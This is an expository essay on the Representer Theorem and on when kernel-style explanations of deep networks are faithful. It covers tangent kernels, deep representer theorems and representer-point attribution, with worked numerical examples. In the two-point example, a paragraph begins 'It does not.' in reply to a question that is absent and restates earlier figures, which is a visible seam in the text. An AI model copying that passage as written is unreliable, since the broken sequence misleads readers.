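# The Representer Theorem and Deep Networks: When Kernel Explanations Are Faithful

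## The Representer Theorem and what a faithful kernel explanation means

The Representer Theorem is a result in statistics and machine learning about fitting functions to data. Many learning methods search an infinite set of functions for the one that best balances fit to the training examples against complexity. For a large family of these problems, the theorem guarantees that the best function is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. Each prediction can therefore be broken down into contributions from individual training examples.

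A deep neural network offers no such breakdown. It passes an input through many layers of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts in small, repeated steps. Several methods nevertheless explain a network's prediction as a weighted sum of similarities to training examples. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of ways to explain language models after training, lists one of them, representer points, among the methods for finding which training examples influenced a prediction. But deep networks violate the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem alone does not justify these explanations. To judge them, it helps to know exactly what the theorem guarantees when its assumptions hold.

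### Kernels and the functions they generate

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores the similarity of two inputs. It must be symmetric and positive semi-definite. Positive semi-definite means that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the double sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is not negative. For n training inputs, the kernel matrix K is the n × n table of their pairwise scores.

The second condition holds exactly when each input x can be given a feature vector φ(x), a list of numbers describing it, so that the kernel is the inner product of two such vectors. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, derive these features for polynomial kernels. If an input is a pair of numbers (s, t) and the kernel is the square of the ordinary inner product, the features are the products s², st, ts and t². The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), falls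 from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart, and its feature vectors are infinitely long. A kernel method doesn't have to compute these vectors, because it needs only the kernel scores. Cuturi (2009), in *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning*, stresses that the kernel matrix is the only thing such an algorithm takes in during training, whether the inputs are proteins, strings or images.

A kernel also generates a space of functions. Hold one input x′ fixed and let the other vary, and the result is a function, k(·, x′). With a Gaussian kernel it is a smooth bump centred on x′. Take all weighted sums of such bumps, add the limits of convergent sequences, and set the inner product of k(·, x) and k(·, x′) equal to k(x, x′). This gives the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Its defining property is that

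f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩

for every function f in the space, so that looking up the value of f at x amounts to taking an inner product with k(·, x). Mathematicians call k(·, x) the representer of evaluation at x, which is where the theorem gets its name.

The norm ‖f‖ in this space measures how complex f is. The reproducing property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(·, x) − k(·, x′)‖. A function with a small norm therefore cannot give very different outputs for two inputs whose features are nearly the same.

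Regularised fitting penalises that complexity because infinitely many functions pass exactly through a finite set of data points, and most of them fluctuate wildly between the points. It minimises a loss, which grows with the errors on the training examples, plus the penalty. Wahba (2013), in *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment*, describes the smoothing spline, the case from which the theorem grew. A smoothing spline is a curve that minimises its squared errors plus λ times the integral of a squared derivative. The curve is stiff when λ is large and follows the data closely when λ is small.

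### The theorem and its proof

Around 1970 Wahba and George Kimeldorf, both then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, noticed that the spline penalty was a norm of the RKHS kind (strictly a seminorm, since it ignores low-degree polynomials). They published the general result in 1971. One of the two, Kimeldorf as Wahba remembers it, had thought it too trivial to submit; the journal accepted it within three weeks. Their version covered squared error with a penalty λ‖f‖². The form now in common use comes from Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*. Let L be any loss that depends on f only through its values at the training inputs, and let g be any strictly increasing function. Then every f in the RKHS that minimises

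L(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) + g(‖f‖)

has the form

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ)

for some real weights a₁, …, aₙ.

The proof uses orthogonal projection, which Wahba calls "a very simple geometric argument". The n functions k(·, xᵢ) span an at most n-dimensional subspace of the RKHS. Projecting any candidate f onto this subspace splits it into p + v, where p is a weighted sum of the k(·, xᵢ) and v is orthogonal to all of them.

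At any training input xⱼ, the reproducing property gives f(xⱼ) = ⟨p, k(·, xⱼ)⟩ + ⟨v, k(·, xⱼ)⟩, and the last term is zero. So f and p agree at every training input and have the same loss. By Pythagoras, ‖f‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖v‖², so if v were not zero, p would have a strictly lower penalty and f would not be a minimiser. Hence v = 0 and f is a weighted sum.

This argument does not require convexity or any particular loss. Only the penalty rules out the component v, which has no effect at the training inputs but can change predictions everywhere else.

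### What the theorem assumes

The kernel has to be fixed before the data are seen, because the projection takes place inside one Hilbert space and the kernel determines that space's geometry. If an analyst tunes the kernel on the training labels and then fits a function with it, the fit is still a weighted sum, but the labels now affect both the weights and the similarity scores. The sum shows only the effect on the weights as a contribution of particular examples, even though deleting an example would also change the scores.

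The theorem requires a penalty that increases with the RKHS norm. If the penalty merely never decreases, Schölkopf and colleagues note, some minimisers may not be weighted sums, but there is always an equally good one that is. The condition can hardly be relaxed further. Dinuzzo and Schölkopf proved in *The Representer Theorem for Hilbert Spaces* that, for a broad family of problems and excluding penalties with certain kinds of jump, a penalty guarantees a weighted-sum solution for every dataset only if it depends on the norm alone and never decreases as the norm grows.

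Some departures from the theorem's conditions are harmless. If the model includes a constant b that the penalty ignores, the solution is b plus a weighted sum, which is the form that defines a kernel machine. If the penalty measures distance from some starting function f₀ rather than from zero, Schölkopf and colleagues show that the solution also includes a multiple of f₀, a part of the prediction that no training example accounts for.

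Finally, the function has to be a minimiser. Hofmann and colleagues point out that an increasing penalty does not prevent the objective from having several local minima; ruling them out requires convexity. The projection argument still covers a local minimum, since shrinking v even slightly lowers the penalty, but it does not cover a function where the optimiser stopped without reaching a minimum.

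An explanation can also take the form of a weighted sum over the training points when the theorem does not apply, so the form is no evidence that it does. Cuturi gives the example of kernel discriminant analysis, a classification method whose objective falls outside the theorem. Its users restrict the search to such sums anyway, which Cuturi calls an arbitrary choice.

### What a user gets

The immediate benefit is computational, since the theorem reduces a search through an infinite-dimensional space to a search for n numbers. With some losses, including the one used by the support vector machine classifier, many of those numbers are zero, so the breakdown is short.

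For explanation, the more important fact is that the weights do not depend on the query, the input whose output we want to predict. Each training example has one weight, and only its similarity to the query changes. If the weights could vary with the query, any function could be written as a weighted sum of similarities, provided each query has a non-zero similarity to at least one training example. We could choose weights for each query that produce the desired value. A formula with query-dependent weights can still be informative, but only because of something other than its form.

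Fixed weights are not necessarily unique. If two training inputs have identical features, the function depends only on the sum of their weights, and how that sum is divided between them is a convention.

In kernel ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ‖f‖², the weights have a closed form, a = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where y is the list of labels and I is the identity matrix. Rearranging gives aᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/λ, so each example's weight is the fitted model's error on it divided by the penalty λ. If the model fits an example perfectly, that example has weight zero, and refitting without it leaves the model unchanged because the other weights already solve the smaller problem.

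The effect of deleting an example also has a closed form. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) sketches a neat derivation due to Golub and colleagues. Delete example i, refit, and record the new model's prediction at xᵢ. Then put the example back with that prediction as its label. Since the refitted model has no error on it, nothing changes. The full fit and the refit therefore differ only in one label, and ridge predictions are linear in the labels. Let H = K(K + λI)⁻¹, the matrix that turns labels into fitted values, which statisticians call the influence matrix. The argument gives

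error at xᵢ after deleting i = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / (1 − Hᵢᵢ).

*Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) uses this formula to estimate how well networks will do on new data, in the regime where they behave like kernel models. Computing the leave-one-out error directly would be impractical for ResNet-152, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, because it would take one full training run per training image.

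The formula concerns the prediction at the deleted point, but the same reasoning applies to any query x. Write the prediction as f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x)yᵢ, where cᵢ(x) is the coefficient on label i. Deleting example i then lowers the prediction at x by cᵢ(x) times the error in the formula above. In kernel ridge regression, we can therefore compute the effect of a deletion without retraining, as long as λ stays the same.

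### Two training points

A small example with two training points, A and B, shows how these quantities differ. Both points have label 1. Each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, so the kernel matrix is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The query has similarity 0.8 to A and 0.4 to B, and λ = 0.5.

The weights solve 1.5a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.5a + 1.5b = 1, which gives 0.5 each. The prediction is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, of which A supplies 0.4 and B supplies 0.2. These contributions differ from the effect of removing an example and refitting. Without A, the remaining equation is 1.5b = 1, and the prediction falls by about 0.33. Without B, it is 1.5a = 1, and the prediction falls by about 0.07.

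It does not. Without A, the weight on B becomes 1/1.5 = 0.667 and the prediction falls by 0.333 to 0.267. Without B, the weight on A becomes 0.667 and the prediction falls by 0.067 to 0.533.

| Training point | Weight | Similarity to query | Share in the sum | Coefficient on its label | Fall if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
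| Total | | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The gap arises because, when one point is removed, the other's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.667 and makes up part of the loss. The query resembles A strongly, so when B is removed, A's extra weight recovers 0.133 of the 0.2 that B had supplied. When A is removed, B's extra weight recovers only 0.067 of A's 0.4. A therefore matters five times as much as B when measured by deletion, but only twice as much when measured by its share.

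A point's share of the prediction and the effect of including it in the fit can even differ in sign. If the similarity between B and the query drops to 0.2 and everything else stays the same, B's share is positive, at 0.1 of a prediction of 0.5. Yet refitting without B raises the prediction to 0.533.

Near-duplicates widen the gap between a point's share of a prediction and the effect of deleting it. If A, B and the query have identical features, A and B each contribute 0.4 to a prediction of 0.8, but deleting either one lowers the prediction by only 0.133. *Semi-supervised learning by search of optimal target vector* gives the general intuition that removing a point from a dense region changes little because its neighbours already predict its label well.

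The coefficients on the labels in the table, 0.5 and 0.1, also add up to the prediction of 0.6, because both labels equal 1. Each coefficient measures how far the prediction would fall if that point's label changed from 1 to 0. So even here, where every assumption holds, the same prediction has two exact breakdowns that assign B different contributions. Since both add up to the prediction, the sum gives no reason to prefer either one.

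### The tangent kernel

Explaining a network this way requires a kernel derived from the network itself. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) measure the similarity of two inputs, x and x′, by how much the output at x′ changes when a small training step changes the output at x. Comparing the outputs themselves does not work, because a network can give two inputs the same output for unrelated reasons.

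Let f(x) be the network's output, a single number for simplicity, and let ∇f(x) be its parameter gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each parameter changes. To raise the output at x by a small amount ε, shift the parameters by ε∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖². To a close approximation, the output at x′ then changes by

ε · ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩ / ‖∇f(x)‖².

If the gradients at x and x′ point the same way, the network cannot learn about x without also changing at x′. If they are orthogonal, the step leaves x′ alone. The inner product in the numerator,

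k(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩,

is the tangent kernel. It is symmetric and positive semi-definite because it is an inner product of feature vectors, with the gradients as the features. Computed on an actual finite network, it is the empirical tangent kernel. A network with several outputs has a small matrix of such inner products for each pair of inputs.

In a plain network without shared parameters, each of these gradient features is the activation of one unit multiplied by the effect that the unit it feeds has on the output. The tangent kernel therefore compares two inputs across all layers at once and weights each activation by how much the output depends on it. A common alternative is to compare activations in a single layer, which the analyst must choose. Charpiat and colleagues also prove that, for standard networks with a single output, two inputs with identical gradients must receive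 identical outputs. Gradient-based similarity is older than deep learning. For example, the Fisher kernel, which Hofmann and colleagues describe, compares two inputs by the gradients of a probability model's log-likelihood.

For a model that is linear in its parameters, f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, the gradient is just φ(x), and the tangent kernel is the ordinary kernel for those features. It stays the same however w moves. The same goes for a network in which only the last layer learns and the earlier layers keep their random starting values. Full training is another matter. Take about the smallest network with two layers, f(x) = u(w₁s + w₂t), where the input is the pair (s, t) and u, w₁ and w₂ are parameters. Its tangent kernel is

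k(x, x′) = (w₁s + w₂t)(w₁s′ + w₂t′) + u²(ss′ + tt′).

With u = 1 and w = (1, 0), this is 2ss′ + tt′, so s counts for twice as much as t. If training on the labels moves w to (3, 0), the measure of similarity changes to 10ss′ + tt′.

That breaks the assumption of a kernel fixed in advance, and the other assumptions rarely hold in practice either. Penalties on networks usually act on the size of the parameters, which in general is not an RKHS norm of the function, and training usually stops without proof that it has reached a minimum. Some results address parts of this problem. Very wide networks can train with an almost constant tangent kernel, and mathematicians have proved separate representer theorems for optimal deep networks. But a kernel explanation of a network trained in the usual way needs some other justification.

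### Four senses of "faithful"

The choice of route depends on what the explanation is for. Madsen and colleagues report no consensus on how to measure interpretability, and they describe a long dispute over attention, a popular explanation method, in which different measures led to conflicting findings. Following Doshi-Velez and Kim, they separate whether people find an explanation useful from whether it reflects the model. Faithfulness concerns the second question, but for kernel explanations it can still mean four things.

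| Sense | Test |
|---|---|
| Exact identity | Add up the terms of the explanation: do they equal the network's output? |
| Output agreement | Fit a separate kernel machine as a stand-in, or surrogate: does it give the network's outputs on unseen inputs? |
| Counterfactual accuracy | Retrain the network without some of its data: does the output change as the attributions predicted? |
| Mechanism match | Find the kernel's main features: are they the ones the network computes with? |

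In the test of counterfactual accuracy, an attribution is a score for each training example's share in a prediction or effect on it. The two-point example showed that this test differs from exact identity. The shares, 0.4 and 0.2, add up to the prediction of 0.6, but neither matches the effect of deleting its example. The deletion effects, 0.333 and 0.067, are correct by construction but add up to 0.4. No single list of numbers could pass both tests in that example. The kernel machine determines both lists, but a user has to use a different one for each test.

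Output agreement is weaker evidence about how a network works than it may seem. Some kernels, including the Gaussian, are universal. Hofmann and colleagues, drawing on work by Steinwart, explain that the functions in such a kernel's RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes. Given enough of a network's outputs to learn from, a Gaussian surrogate can therefore imitate almost any network, including one whose internal features look nothing like Gaussian bumps. Matching the outputs of one trained network also does not ensure that the surrogate predicts what the network would have become on other data, because retraining could change the network's features while the surrogate's kernel stays the same.

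Mechanism match depends on what counts as a kernel's main features. The usual choice is the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, which are patterns of outputs across the training set that the kernel treats independently. Ridge regression multiplies the component of the labels along each pattern by μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the pattern's eigenvalue, so the model fits the patterns with the largest eigenvalues most readily. In the two-point example, the model keeps three quarters of the pattern "A and B alike", which has eigenvalue 1.5, and half of the pattern "A and B opposite", which has eigenvalue 0.5.

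A kernel can use the same features as a network and still give outputs that don't match the network's. For example, a trained network's output is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer. A new ridge regression on those activations uses the same features, but it minimises its own loss with its own penalty, so its weights and predictions can differ from the network's.

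## Theorems about optimal deep networks

The Representer Theorem describes the solution of an optimisation problem over functions. To extend it to deep networks, several mathematicians have posed problems of the same kind whose solutions are networks. In some of their theorems, the solution is still a sum over training examples, but both the kernel and the weights depend on the data. In others, the solution is a sum over neurons, mostly because the penalty is different.

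### Which penalties give a sum over training examples

Dinuzzo and Schölkopf showed that the penalty has to be a non-decreasing function of the norm. Argyriou, Micchelli and Pontil (2008) had already proved this for differentiable penalties in *When is there a representer theorem?*, and their argument makes it easy to see why.

Suppose that, for every dataset, at least one of the exact fits with the smallest penalty Ω is a weighted sum of the training inputs. For any vector w, this holds for the dataset whose only input is w, with target output ‖w‖². The only multiple of w that fits this dataset is w itself, so w has the smallest penalty of any exact fit. If p is orthogonal to w, then w + p also fits exactly, and hence Ω(w + p) ≥ Ω(w). If Ω is also differentiable, this inequality forces it to be constant on every sphere centred on the origin, so it depends on the norm alone. Argyriou and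 colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the same conclusion holds for penalised fitting with the usual losses, including squared error.

This rules out a popular penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. With a single training input, (2, 1), and label 2, the multiple of the input that fits is (0.8, 0.4), which has a penalty of 1.2. The vector (1, 0) also fits and has a smaller penalty, 1, but it is not a multiple of the training input.

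That solution has a different structure. The vectors with a penalty of at most 1 form a diamond, and (1, 0) is one of its four corners. With n training examples, there is always a fit with the smallest possible penalty that combines at most n corners. The corners depend on the penalty, not the data. Sums over neurons arise in the same way.

Argyriou and colleagues consider several related tasks, each with its own parameter vector, and allow each vector to be a weighted sum of the inputs from all the tasks. An example from one task can therefore contribute to predictions on another. A representer theorem of this form holds for more penalties than in the single-output case, including the trace norm, which favours parameter vectors that lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace.

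Penalties on networks often lead to Banach spaces, which have a norm but in general no inner product. Schlegel (2018), in another paper called *When is there a Representer Theorem?*, stopped requiring the penalty to be differentiable and treated Banach spaces whose norms are smooth and strictly curved in a uniform way. Almost the same condition applies in these spaces. The penalty must be a non-decreasing function of the norm, except possibly at a countable set of radii where it jumps.

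Every element f of such a space has a dual element, a linear functional that takes over the role of the inner product with f. Schlegel's theorem expresses the dual element of the solution, rather than the solution itself, as a weighted sum over the data. In a Hilbert space the two are equivalent, but in any other Banach space the map between an element and its dual is nonlinear. For example, if the penalty is the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates, each coordinate of the solution is the cube root of a weighted sum of the training inputs' coordinates. The examples' contributions are added inside the cube root, so the prediction no longer splits into one term per example.

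In a sequel of the same title, Schlegel (2019) extended the result to all reflexive Banach spaces, which are those that coincide with the dual of their dual, and argued that it cannot be extended further. Schlegel also proved that, in most cases, every qualifying penalty gives the same solution when the data must be fitted exactly, so the choice of space determines that solution.

### Compositions of kernel functions

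*A representer theorem for deep kernel learning* (Bohn, Griebel and Rieger, 2017) still uses Hilbert spaces, but composes functions from several of them. With two layers, the model is f(g(x)), where the inner function g maps an input to a list of d numbers and the outer function f maps that list to a prediction. Each function belongs to its own RKHS, and the learning problem is to minimise the loss plus a strictly increasing penalty on each function's norm.

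The projection proof of the classical theorem works here one layer at a time. The loss depends on g only through its values at the training inputs, and on f only through its values at the n points g(x₁), …, g(xₙ). Removing the part of either function that is orthogonal to the kernel functions at those points leaves the loss as it was and lowers the penalty. Hence

f(g(x)) = a₁K(g(x₁), g(x)) + … + aₙK(g(xₙ), g(x)),

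where K is the outer kernel. The inner function is in turn a weighted sum of inner-kernel values at the training inputs, with d weights for each input. The argument extends to any number of layers.

The result is a kernel machine, but its kernel, K(g(x), g(x′)), is learned during the minimisation, as *Analysis of Structured Deep Kernel Networks* (2021) points out. Each training example has a weight aᵢ in the outer sum and d weights inside g, and those d weights affect the similarity of every pair of inputs. The terms of the outer sum pass the test of exact identity but leave out the examples' influence through g. The closed formula for deletions in kernel ridge regression no longer applies, because refitting without an example changes g.

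The theorem reduces the two-layer problem to finding n(1 + d) numbers, which is 300 for 100 examples and d = 2. These can still be hard to find. With a convex loss and penalty, finding the outer weights for a fixed g is a convex problem, but finding g is usually a non-convex one, and Bohn and colleagues warn of many local minima. In their experiments with 100 points in a square, they ran the optimiser from 64 random starting points and kept the best result.

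One target function in those experiments had a sharp ridge along the square's diagonal, but the outer kernel suited functions whose creases run parallel to an axis. The learned g moved the points so that the ridge lined up with an axis, and the two-layer fit was visibly more accurate than a one-layer fit with the same kernel. This is a small example of feature learning, in which a model's internal representation changes to suit the task. A representer theorem still holds here, but with a kernel that depends on the labels.

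The model differs considerably from an ordinary network. Bohn and colleagues show how to draw the two-layer version as a network, but that network's inputs are the similarities of x to all n training examples, and its hidden layer has one unit for each example. In an ordinary network, the designer chooses the number of units without reference to the data, and no unit corresponds to a particular example.

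### Learned activation functions

Unser (2018), in *A representer theorem for deep neural networks*, starts from a more familiar design, in which each neuron applies an activation function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Designers usually choose the same function for all neurons, most often the ReLU, (z)₊ = max(z, 0). Unser instead trains a separate activation function for each neuron along with the weights.

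The objective consists of the loss, a penalty on the weights, and a penalty on the shape of each activation function. For a piecewise-linear function, the shape penalty is the total size of its changes in slope, which is 0 for a straight line and 1 for a ReLU. Unser fixes the length of each neuron's weight vector at 1 because otherwise training could reduce the shape penalty just by moving scale from the activation functions into the weights.

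If the problem has a solution, it has one in which every activation function is a linear spline,

σ(z) = b₁ + b₂z + c₁(z − τ₁)₊ + … + c_K(z − τ_K)₊,

with at most n − 2 knots τₖ, the points where the slope changes.

To prove this, take an optimal network, run the n training inputs through it, and record the n pairs of values that enter and leave one neuron. Replacing that neuron's activation function with any other function through the same pairs leaves all the training outputs unchanged. The optimal activation must therefore have the least bending of any function through those pairs, and a spline with at most n − 2 knots always achieves this minimum.

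The knots need not lie at data points. Suppose the values entering a neuron are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the values leaving it are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The function (z − 1.5)₊ fits them with a single knot at 1.5, between two data points. Joining the data points with straight lines gives the same penalty, because the slope rises by 0.5 at both 1 and 2, for the same total rise of 1. Both functions are optimal, so the minimiser isn't unique.

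Compare this with a penalty on the squared slope, which Unser describes as the precursor of kernel methods. It has one solution, which joins the dots and stays flat outside them:

0.5(z − 1)₊ + 0.5(z − 2)₊ − (z − 3)₊.

Every term in this sum is located at a data point. The only term in (z − 1.5)₊ is located between two data points, and the formula gives no way to divide it among the four data points.

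The difference is clearer if we delete the data point at 1. The other three points then have exactly one optimal fit, 0.25z + 0.75(z − 2)₊. The knot moves from 1.5 to 2, its coefficient falls from 1 to 0.75, and a new linear term appears. We could not have predicted this by removing a term from the old sum, because it had no term for the deleted point. In a full network, the values entering the neuron would shift too, because retraining also changes the weights in earlier layers.

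### Sums over neurons

Each of Unser's sums describes a function of one variable inside a neuron. In *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, Parhi and Nowak (2020) found a counterpart for functions of many variables, in which the whole solution is a network with one hidden layer. In *Compositional Function Spaces for Deep Learning*, Parhi and Nowak (2026) revisit the deep version, which they first published in 2022.

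Their penalty measures how much a function bends, added up over all directions and positions. The formal definition uses the Radon transform, which gives a function's integral over every hyperplane. With one input variable, the penalty reduces to Unser's penalty on changes in slope. A ReLU neuron, v(⟨w, x⟩ − b)₊, is zero on one side of a hyperplane and linear on the other, so it bends only along the hyperplane, and its penalty is |v|‖w‖. If no two neurons duplicate each other, the penalty of a network with one hidden layer is the sum of its neurons' penalties.

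This penalty behaves like the sum of absolute values. Apart from linear terms, which cost nothing, the corners of its unit ball are single ReLU neurons. So among all the functions in this infinite-dimensional Banach space that fit n examples exactly, there is a cheapest one of the form

f(x) = v₁(⟨w₁, x⟩ − b₁)₊ + … + v_K(⟨w_K, x⟩ − b_K)₊ + ⟨c, x⟩ + c₀,

with K at most n. If the function has D outputs, the bound becomes the smaller of n² and nD.

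For deep networks, Parhi and Nowak chain such functions together and add up the penalties. Their proof follows Unser's. They run the data through an optimal solution, record each layer's inputs and outputs, and observe that each layer must fit those pairs with the smallest possible penalty. They can then replace every layer with a finite set of neurons, at most the smaller of n² and nd for a layer with d outputs. The resulting network has weight matrices of limited rank and skip connections, which carry a layer's input linearly past its neurons.

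The penalty is also closely linked to weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that many developers use in training. Multiplying the weights and bias that feed a ReLU neuron by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, does not change the network's output. Suppose the incoming weight vector has length 1 and the outgoing one has length 4. Half the sum of their squares is 8.5. If we rescale both to length 2, it falls to 4, which is the product of the original lengths and the lowest value any rescaling can give. So when training reaches a minimum, each neuron contributes the product of its two lengths to the weight decay term, which is the same as Parhi and Nowak's penalty. For these networks, weight decay therefore acts on functions like a sum of absolute values, which tends to favour few active neurons, even though it looks like the squared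 norm of the classical theorem.

Here n is only an upper bound on the number of neurons an optimal solution needs. Unlike the n terms in the classical theorem, these neurons do not each correspond to a training example, and a neuron's direction, offset and coefficient can all depend on the whole dataset. The sum therefore does not identify which training examples are responsible for a prediction.

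This form also gives no information about how well a network was trained, because any ReLU network of this design is a finite sum of neurons in each layer, whether training went well or badly. The theorem establishes that some such network is optimal among all functions in a much larger space.

### From a minimiser to a trained network

Applying any of these theorems to a network trained in practice requires showing that training minimised the theorem's objective. Unser's theorem requires activation functions that are free to vary, with a penalty on their shape. Parhi and Nowak's deep theorem requires narrow linear layers between the ReLU layers, skip connections without a penalty, and weight decay on the matrices on both sides of each ReLU layer.

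It would also need enough neurons. Parhi and Nowak guarantee that the best network is also the best function if each ReLU layer has at least as many neurons as their bound. With 50,000 training images and layers that output 512 numbers, the bound is 25.6 million neurons per layer. A narrower network may still contain an optimal function, but proving that would need a separate argument. Theorems in this field often restrict width. *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks* (2024), by Shilton and co-authors, considers networks beyond the over-parameterised regime, where networks have far more parameters than they need to fit their data.

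Even with the right objective, gradient descent on a non-convex loss can settle in a local minimum or stop short of one. Unser acknowledges that the global optimum is often hard to reach, but notes that the proof also applies to local minima and saddle points. Bohn and colleagues' formula also holds at a local minimum, for the same reason the classical formula does, so it can hold for a solution that is far from the best. Parhi and Nowak's result guarantees less at a local minimum, where the network need not fit the data with the smallest possible regularization penalty and the bound on the number of neurons need not apply.

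In kernel ridge regression, a solution whose objective is close to the minimum is also close to the form in the theorem. The orthogonal component v adds λ‖v‖² to the objective, so if the objective is within ε of its minimum, ‖v‖² is at most ε/λ. The same calculation works layer by layer for Bohn and colleagues' compositions when the penalties are squared norms. But it requires a value for ε, and for a non-convex loss there is no general practical way to find out how far the current value is above the global minimum. The bound also weakens as λ shrinks, so it is loose for a network trained with a very light penalty.

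Some networks are trained without an explicit penalty. Gradient descent may still favour some functions over others that fit equally well, an effect known as implicit regularisation. Parhi and Nowak set this effect aside and call their perspective "agnostic to any optimization algorithm". Extending their theorem to these networks would require proving that gradient descent favours the same functions as their penalty does.

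Bohn and colleagues want a mathematical foundation for algorithms that compose functions, and a finite problem that standard optimisers can work on. Unser wants to make the choice of activation functions part of training, and cites experiments by Agostinelli and colleagues in which learned piecewise-linear activations cut an image classifier's error by 9.4% and 7.5% on two benchmarks, relative to fixed ReLUs. Parhi and Nowak want to know what kinds of functions deep networks learn, and why weight decay, skip connections and sparsity help. None of the three papers presents its theorem as a way to trace a prediction back to training examples. Doing that for a network as actually trained requires a formula derived from the training run or from the point where it stopped.

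## Exact formulas that write a trained network as a sum over training examples

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss is a sum over the training examples, so each step is also a sum with one term per example. If the parameters stop changing, those terms must cancel the gradient of any penalty on the parameters. Both facts lead to formulas that write a network's output as a sum over its training examples, whether or not training found the best possible network.

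Such a sum is a kernel machine only if its similarity score is a valid kernel and its weights and constant do not depend on the query.

### Representer points

Most networks end with a linear layer. If h(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer and w holds the last layer's weights, the output is f(x) = ⟨w, h(x)⟩. A classifier has one such output per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, study networks trained to minimise

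(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖w‖²,

where ℓ is the loss on one example and the penalty acts on the last layer. Let ℓ′ᵢ be the derivative of example i's loss with respect to the output f(xᵢ). At a stationary point, where the gradient of the objective is zero, the part of the gradient that belongs to w gives

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ h(xᵢ) + 2λw = 0.

Solving for w and substituting the result into f(x) = ⟨w, h(x)⟩ gives

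f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ⟨h(xᵢ), h(x)⟩, with aᵢ = −ℓ′ᵢ / (2λn).

This is a kernel machine in the strict sense. The kernel is an inner product of features, the weights do not depend on the query, and the constant is zero.

With squared error, the weight is (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/(λn), which is the kernel ridge regression formula with λn in place of λ. Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If p is the probability the network gives to class j on example i, the example's weight for class j is (1 − p)/(2λn) when j is its label and −p/(2λn) when it is not. So if an example's features have a positive inner product with the query's, the example raises the query's score for the example's own class and lowers the scores for the others. Yeh and colleagues call the positive contributions excitatory and the negative ones inhibitory.

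The derivation works at any stationary point, including a local minimum or a saddle point, because it doesn't involve comparing the network with other functions. But training has to reach that point accurately. If a small gradient r is left over, the formula misses the output by ⟨r, h(x)⟩/(2λ). With λ = 0.001, a value that Yeh and colleagues use, this multiplies the leftover gradient by 500, so their recommendation to finish training the last layer with a more precise optimiser makes sense. Without a penalty, w drops out of the equation and there is no formula.

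The derivation also takes the features h as given. It would still hold if the earlier layers had random weights or had been trained on a different dataset, so the sum omits any effect a training example had on the features. An example could be the reason the earlier layers detect a shape that many predictions rely on, and still have a weight near zero because the network now fits it well. The outer sum in Bohn and colleagues' theorem has a similar gap.

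### Refitting a network that is already trained

Developers often train without this particular penalty, and retraining with it could produce a different network. For a network that already exists, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the penalty, using the original network's outputs as targets instead of the labels. The formula for aᵢ still holds, but ℓ′ᵢ has changed. For the cross-entropy between two sets of probabilities, it is the refitted probability minus the original one, so for each class

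aᵢ = (original probability − refitted probability) / (2λn).

The weight measures how far the refit falls short of the original network at xᵢ. For hidden layers with ReLU activations, Yeh and colleagues use a different loss, which makes the weight the gap between the original and refitted activations. If the refit matched the original at every training input, all the weights would be zero, and so would the refitted w. The penalty prevents a perfect match, and its strength affects which examples have the largest gaps.

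The strength of the refit's penalty, λ, can change which training example matters more, even when the network being explained is the same. Take a two-class network with one logit, a single last-layer feature with weight w = 2, and two training inputs, A with feature value 1 and B with feature value 4. With λ = 0.055, the refit shrinks w to about 1, of which A contributes 0.68 and B 0.32. With λ = 0.37, it shrinks w to about 0.5, of which A contributes 0.18 and B 0.32. Sui, Wu and Sanner, in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, saw this kind of sensitivity in an image classifier, and they object that the method explains the refitted network rather than the original.

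A more basic problem is that nothing in the derivation requires the xᵢ to be training inputs. The refit uses the labels only through the original network's outputs, so we could refit the last layer on images the network had never seen, and the refitted output would still be an equally exact sum over those images.

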